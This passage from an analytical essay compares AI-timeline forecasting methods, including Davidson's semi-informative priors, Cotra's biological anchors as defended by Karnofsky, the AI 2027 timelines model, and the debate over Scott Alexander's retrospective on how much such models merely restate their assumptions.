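| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 0.09 bits |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 0.28 bits |
| 1/100 | 13.9% | 8.9% | 0.72 bits |
| 1/2 | 94% | 20% | 6.0 bits |

The first three values cover the range Davidson favours. Across that range, a tenfold disagreement about the first year shrinks to a sixfold disagreement about the forecast for 2036, so 64 years without AGI hardly narrow the gap. The last value, 1/2, comes from Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating the probability of events that have never happened. Davidson rejects it because it implies that the founders of the field should have expected AGI within a year with 50% probability. The data determine most of the forecast only when the prior is this extreme.

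Davidson says openly that the first-trial probability affects the result more than any other input. He sets it by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies, a method he calls highly subjective. Counting attempts by research effort or compute instead of calendar years raises the probability of AGI. His central estimate, a weighted mixture of the three ways of counting, is an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and other choices he finds plausible give 1% to 18%. He notes that the output is technically a posterior, since it is already updated on the fact that nobody had built AGI by the end of 2020.

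Forecasters also have to judge how much past failures should lower the estimated chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) gives the example of a first-trial probability of 1/100. After 100 failures, the yearly chance falls to 1/200 at Davidson's preferred setting, but only to 1/110 if the forecaster starts out ten times as confident in the 1/100 estimate.

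Davidson fully accepts that his forecast restates its assumptions. This does no harm as long as readers treat the forecast as a starting point. Updating it requires evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI, which his framework deliberately leaves out. Epoch AI listed this omission as a weakness in 2022 because AI systems were clearly far from AGI, so ignoring that made the near-term probabilities too high. In 2026 the same omission probably makes them too low.

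### Bounds instead of dates

In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defends Cotra's model while agreeing with most of the specific criticisms of it. He says that, unlike climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter, such as how hard it is to get training data for some tasks. It also treats transformative AI as the product of one huge trial-and-error training run, which he considers unlikely. He therefore uses the model to ask which timeline probabilities a reasonable person could hold, given how much compute will become affordable, rather than to predict a date.

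| Transformative AI by | Karnofsky's estimate | Lowest view he could sympathise with | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% | 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 2100 | two in three | one in three | 90% |

Someone who chooses the bottom of every range expects transformative AI after 2100, while someone who chooses the top gives it a 50% chance by 2036. The estimates also include adjustments from outside the model. Karnofsky would be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by 2060. On most topics he would put that at 60–65%, but he lowers it to 50% because he thinks such a claim carries a burden of proof.

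The bounds are wide, but they exclude some serious views. Davidson's central estimates of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 are below both lower bounds, though he was forecasting a slightly different milestone. Karnofsky describes Cotra's model as a tool for updating from conventional wisdom, and perhaps from priors like Davidson's. Raising a probability from 20% to two in three multiplies the odds by eight, more than the factor of six that Barnett thought people were wrongly using. An update that large depends on believing that compute matching the higher anchors would probably be enough.

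A calculation gives an upper bound only if the method it describes would work, and in 2021 Yudkowsky suspected that it wouldn't. He expected a GPT model scaled up to brain size to level off not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought that something close to the GPT design would probably work, given decades of improvement. Progress since then supports Karnofsky, since models have gone far beyond GPT-4 and, as Alexander notes, no new paradigm has replaced deep learning. The evidence isn't decisive, because the newer models also rely on training methods and long reasoning at run time that Yudkowsky's guess didn't cover.

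Karnofsky accepts that the model can't supply a date but denies that this makes it uninformative. His upper limits on reasonable probabilities have held up less well than his lower limits. He had little sympathy for anyone giving more than 50% by 2036, but a forecaster who now has a median of 2030 is above that limit.

### Conditional forecasts

Cotra's report contains another defence, which Karnofsky quotes in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She wrote that the model estimates the probability that some project could afford the compute to train a transformative model with contemporary methods, assuming that spending, prices and algorithms follow their usual trends. It does not directly estimate the probability of transformative AI. She expected the model to overstate that probability in the near term, around 2025, because data, testing and regulation would hold developers back, and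 to understate it for dates like 2075, because by then people would probably have found another route.

A forecast that is conditional on a trend isn't refuted when the trend fails. Someone can rerun the model with the new trend, which is how Crox's review of Davidson's model and the rebuilt version of Cotra's model produced dates around 2030. This is an advantage over a bare opinion, which has no inputs to replace.

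This defence is only partial, however, because Cotra's condition covers growth but not the requirement distribution. If the modeller makes the requirement conditional too, the forecast shows only that a given requirement and growth rate imply a given date. Nobody disputes that arithmetic, but the critics' complaint is that the model contains nothing more.

Besides stating the condition, Cotra weighed the distortions in both directions and wrote that readers should take the probabilities as a rough central estimate of when transformative AI would arrive. She admitted that she had combined many considerations in her head that a fully transparent analysis would keep separate, so readers can't tell how much the final number depends on the model and how much on her judgement. Barnett's 2045 date and Lifland's later dates are easier to check, because each of them published the model's result and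 a separate adjustment for factors outside it.

### Opening the judgement to criticism

In AXRP's *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a 2026 podcast interview, the host asked whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and forecast 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called the reliance on intuition "an unavoidable problem". He thinks it will last until forecasters roughly agree on which trend to extend and what level of it would count as full automation of coding.

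METR's time horizons came closer to this than any earlier measure, but Lifland thinks they still leave a lot of room for disagreement. They are also becoming less useful, because AI systems can now do most of the tasks in METR's set. METR has trouble measuring how much AI speeds up programmers because programmers no longer want to work without it. Hard enough benchmarks have become so difficult to write that people are giving up. Lifland had expected the trends to get clearer as AGI approached, but the ones he relied on are getting less clear.

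The interview also supports the critics on one point. The timelines model came late in the writing of *AI 2027*, when moving the scenario to another year would have taken a lot of work. Lifland says the model mainly explained the group's reasoning, and they did not derive the story's dates from it. Even so, it moved his median for broadly superhuman AI from the mid-2030s to about 2031. Kokotajlo moved his median later, to 2028, largely because of the model. A model that only restated its makers' beliefs would not have moved them in opposite directions, although part of Lifland's change came from METR's new data.

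Lifland and Kokotajlo defended publishing their forecast, arguing that a flawed model shows readers where the estimates come from and lets others correct or replace it. They paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the parameters to fit his beliefs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said that having so many free parameters was a reason to distrust the forecast. They thus conceded the charge but defended making their judgements visible.

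The record of corrections partly supports this. Outside critics found errors that moved Lifland's median by more than two years, which would have been impossible if the forecast had been a private hunch. But they could only show that a formula behaved strangely, not that a required horizon of ten years was wrong.

Yudkowsky worries that a long, careful report full of alternative calculations makes readers give the result more authority than it deserves, however many caveats it includes. Forecasters can also describe the uncertainty without publishing an estimate. In the discussion that followed Alexander's retrospective, one commenter recalled writing a 2015 report on the future market for carbon fibre in cars. Reasonable assumptions gave answers more than a thousandfold apart, so he left out the estimate, explained why, and gave his employers a flowchart of scenarios and how to respond to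 each.

### The argument over Alexander's retrospective

Scott Alexander denies the charge most directly, on Astral Codex Ten. He says he never fully understood nostalgebraist's complaint, because every forecast has background assumptions, such as that no meteor hits the Earth. Given those assumptions, he thinks the model does a "useful not-just-assumption-repeating job" of calculating when transformative AI will arrive. He argues that with correct growth rates, the model would have forecast in 2020 that transformative AI would arrive around 2030, which would have surprised almost everyone at the time.

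Alexander's argument holds for the growth half of the model. A calculation only draws out what its inputs imply, but people often miss what their own beliefs imply, and few in 2020 had worked out what a tenfold yearly gain would mean. He also concedes that nostalgebraist was "spiritually correct", because a model that looks complicated can depend on one or two inputs, although the crucial input turned out to be algorithmic progress rather than Moore's law.

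A rebuttal on the forum LessWrong argued that the calculation was never the difficult part. It compared Cotra's method to a Fermi estimate, which multiplies several rough guesses. If five guesses are each off by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by less than a factor of five. If one guess has no connection to reality, neither does the product. Cotra's rebuilt requirement distribution is about 3.7 orders of magnitude wide. Adding an input that uncertain to the five good guesses raises the typical error from a factor of five to a factor of several thousand, and improving the other inputs barely helps.

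The rebuttal also says that Cotra got the requirement seriously wrong, and that Kokotajlo improved on her forecast mainly by replacing it. It's too early to know whether this is right. Her growth rates were clearly wrong, but training runs so far have ruled out only 7% of her rebuilt distribution. If transformative AI arrived in 2029 with 10^32 FLOP in 2020 algorithms, that would be at about the 21st percentile of the distribution, which is lower than she expected but not a serious miss.

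The rebuttal is more persuasive about the anchors themselves. Nematode worms account for over 90% of the computation in the evolution anchor, which the author takes as a sign that the process generating the estimates had become disconnected from the question. Alexander argues that the extreme anchors cancel out. The author replies with the example of an economist whose growth forecast gives a one in ten chance to the Second Coming and one in ten to alien technology. Those two possibilities might leave the average sensible, but nobody would trust the middle of that forecast, so the cancelling is no evidence that the median was right.

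They also disagree about whether the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected has already happened. The rebuttal cites reasoning models, which improve by computing for longer when they answer. By its figures, GPT-5 took only about 2.5 times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took a hundred times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 was as large an improvement as those generations were, longer reasoning saved about 1.6 OOM of training compute, or a year and a half of growth at the measured rate. This change in how compute becomes capability is real but small compared with the twelve OOM that Cotra's forecast had to cover, which is roughly Alexander's view.

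The rebuttal concludes that Yudkowsky was right and Cotra wrong because AI now seems much closer than 2050. This gives his argument too much credit. When pressed in his own dialogue, he separated the claim that biological estimates reveal little about the date from the claim that his own model suggested an earlier one. AI seeming closer supports the second claim, not the first. He also gave few dates that anyone could score. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Alexander's original essay on the dispute, mentions a not entirely serious bet at even odds on 2030.

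In a related exchange, two people discussed how far to update on a weak argument that is still the best available. One thought people should hardly update, because someone could produce a weak argument for any year, so the existence of one is little evidence for that year over another. The other replied that even a poor argument can justify a large update for people who have barely formed an opinion. He gave the example of Open Philanthropy, which began working around 2016 on the possibility of AGI within two decades, when almost everyone expected it to take much longer. That decision required only a non-trivial chance of early AGI, which a broad prior could imply without predicting a date.
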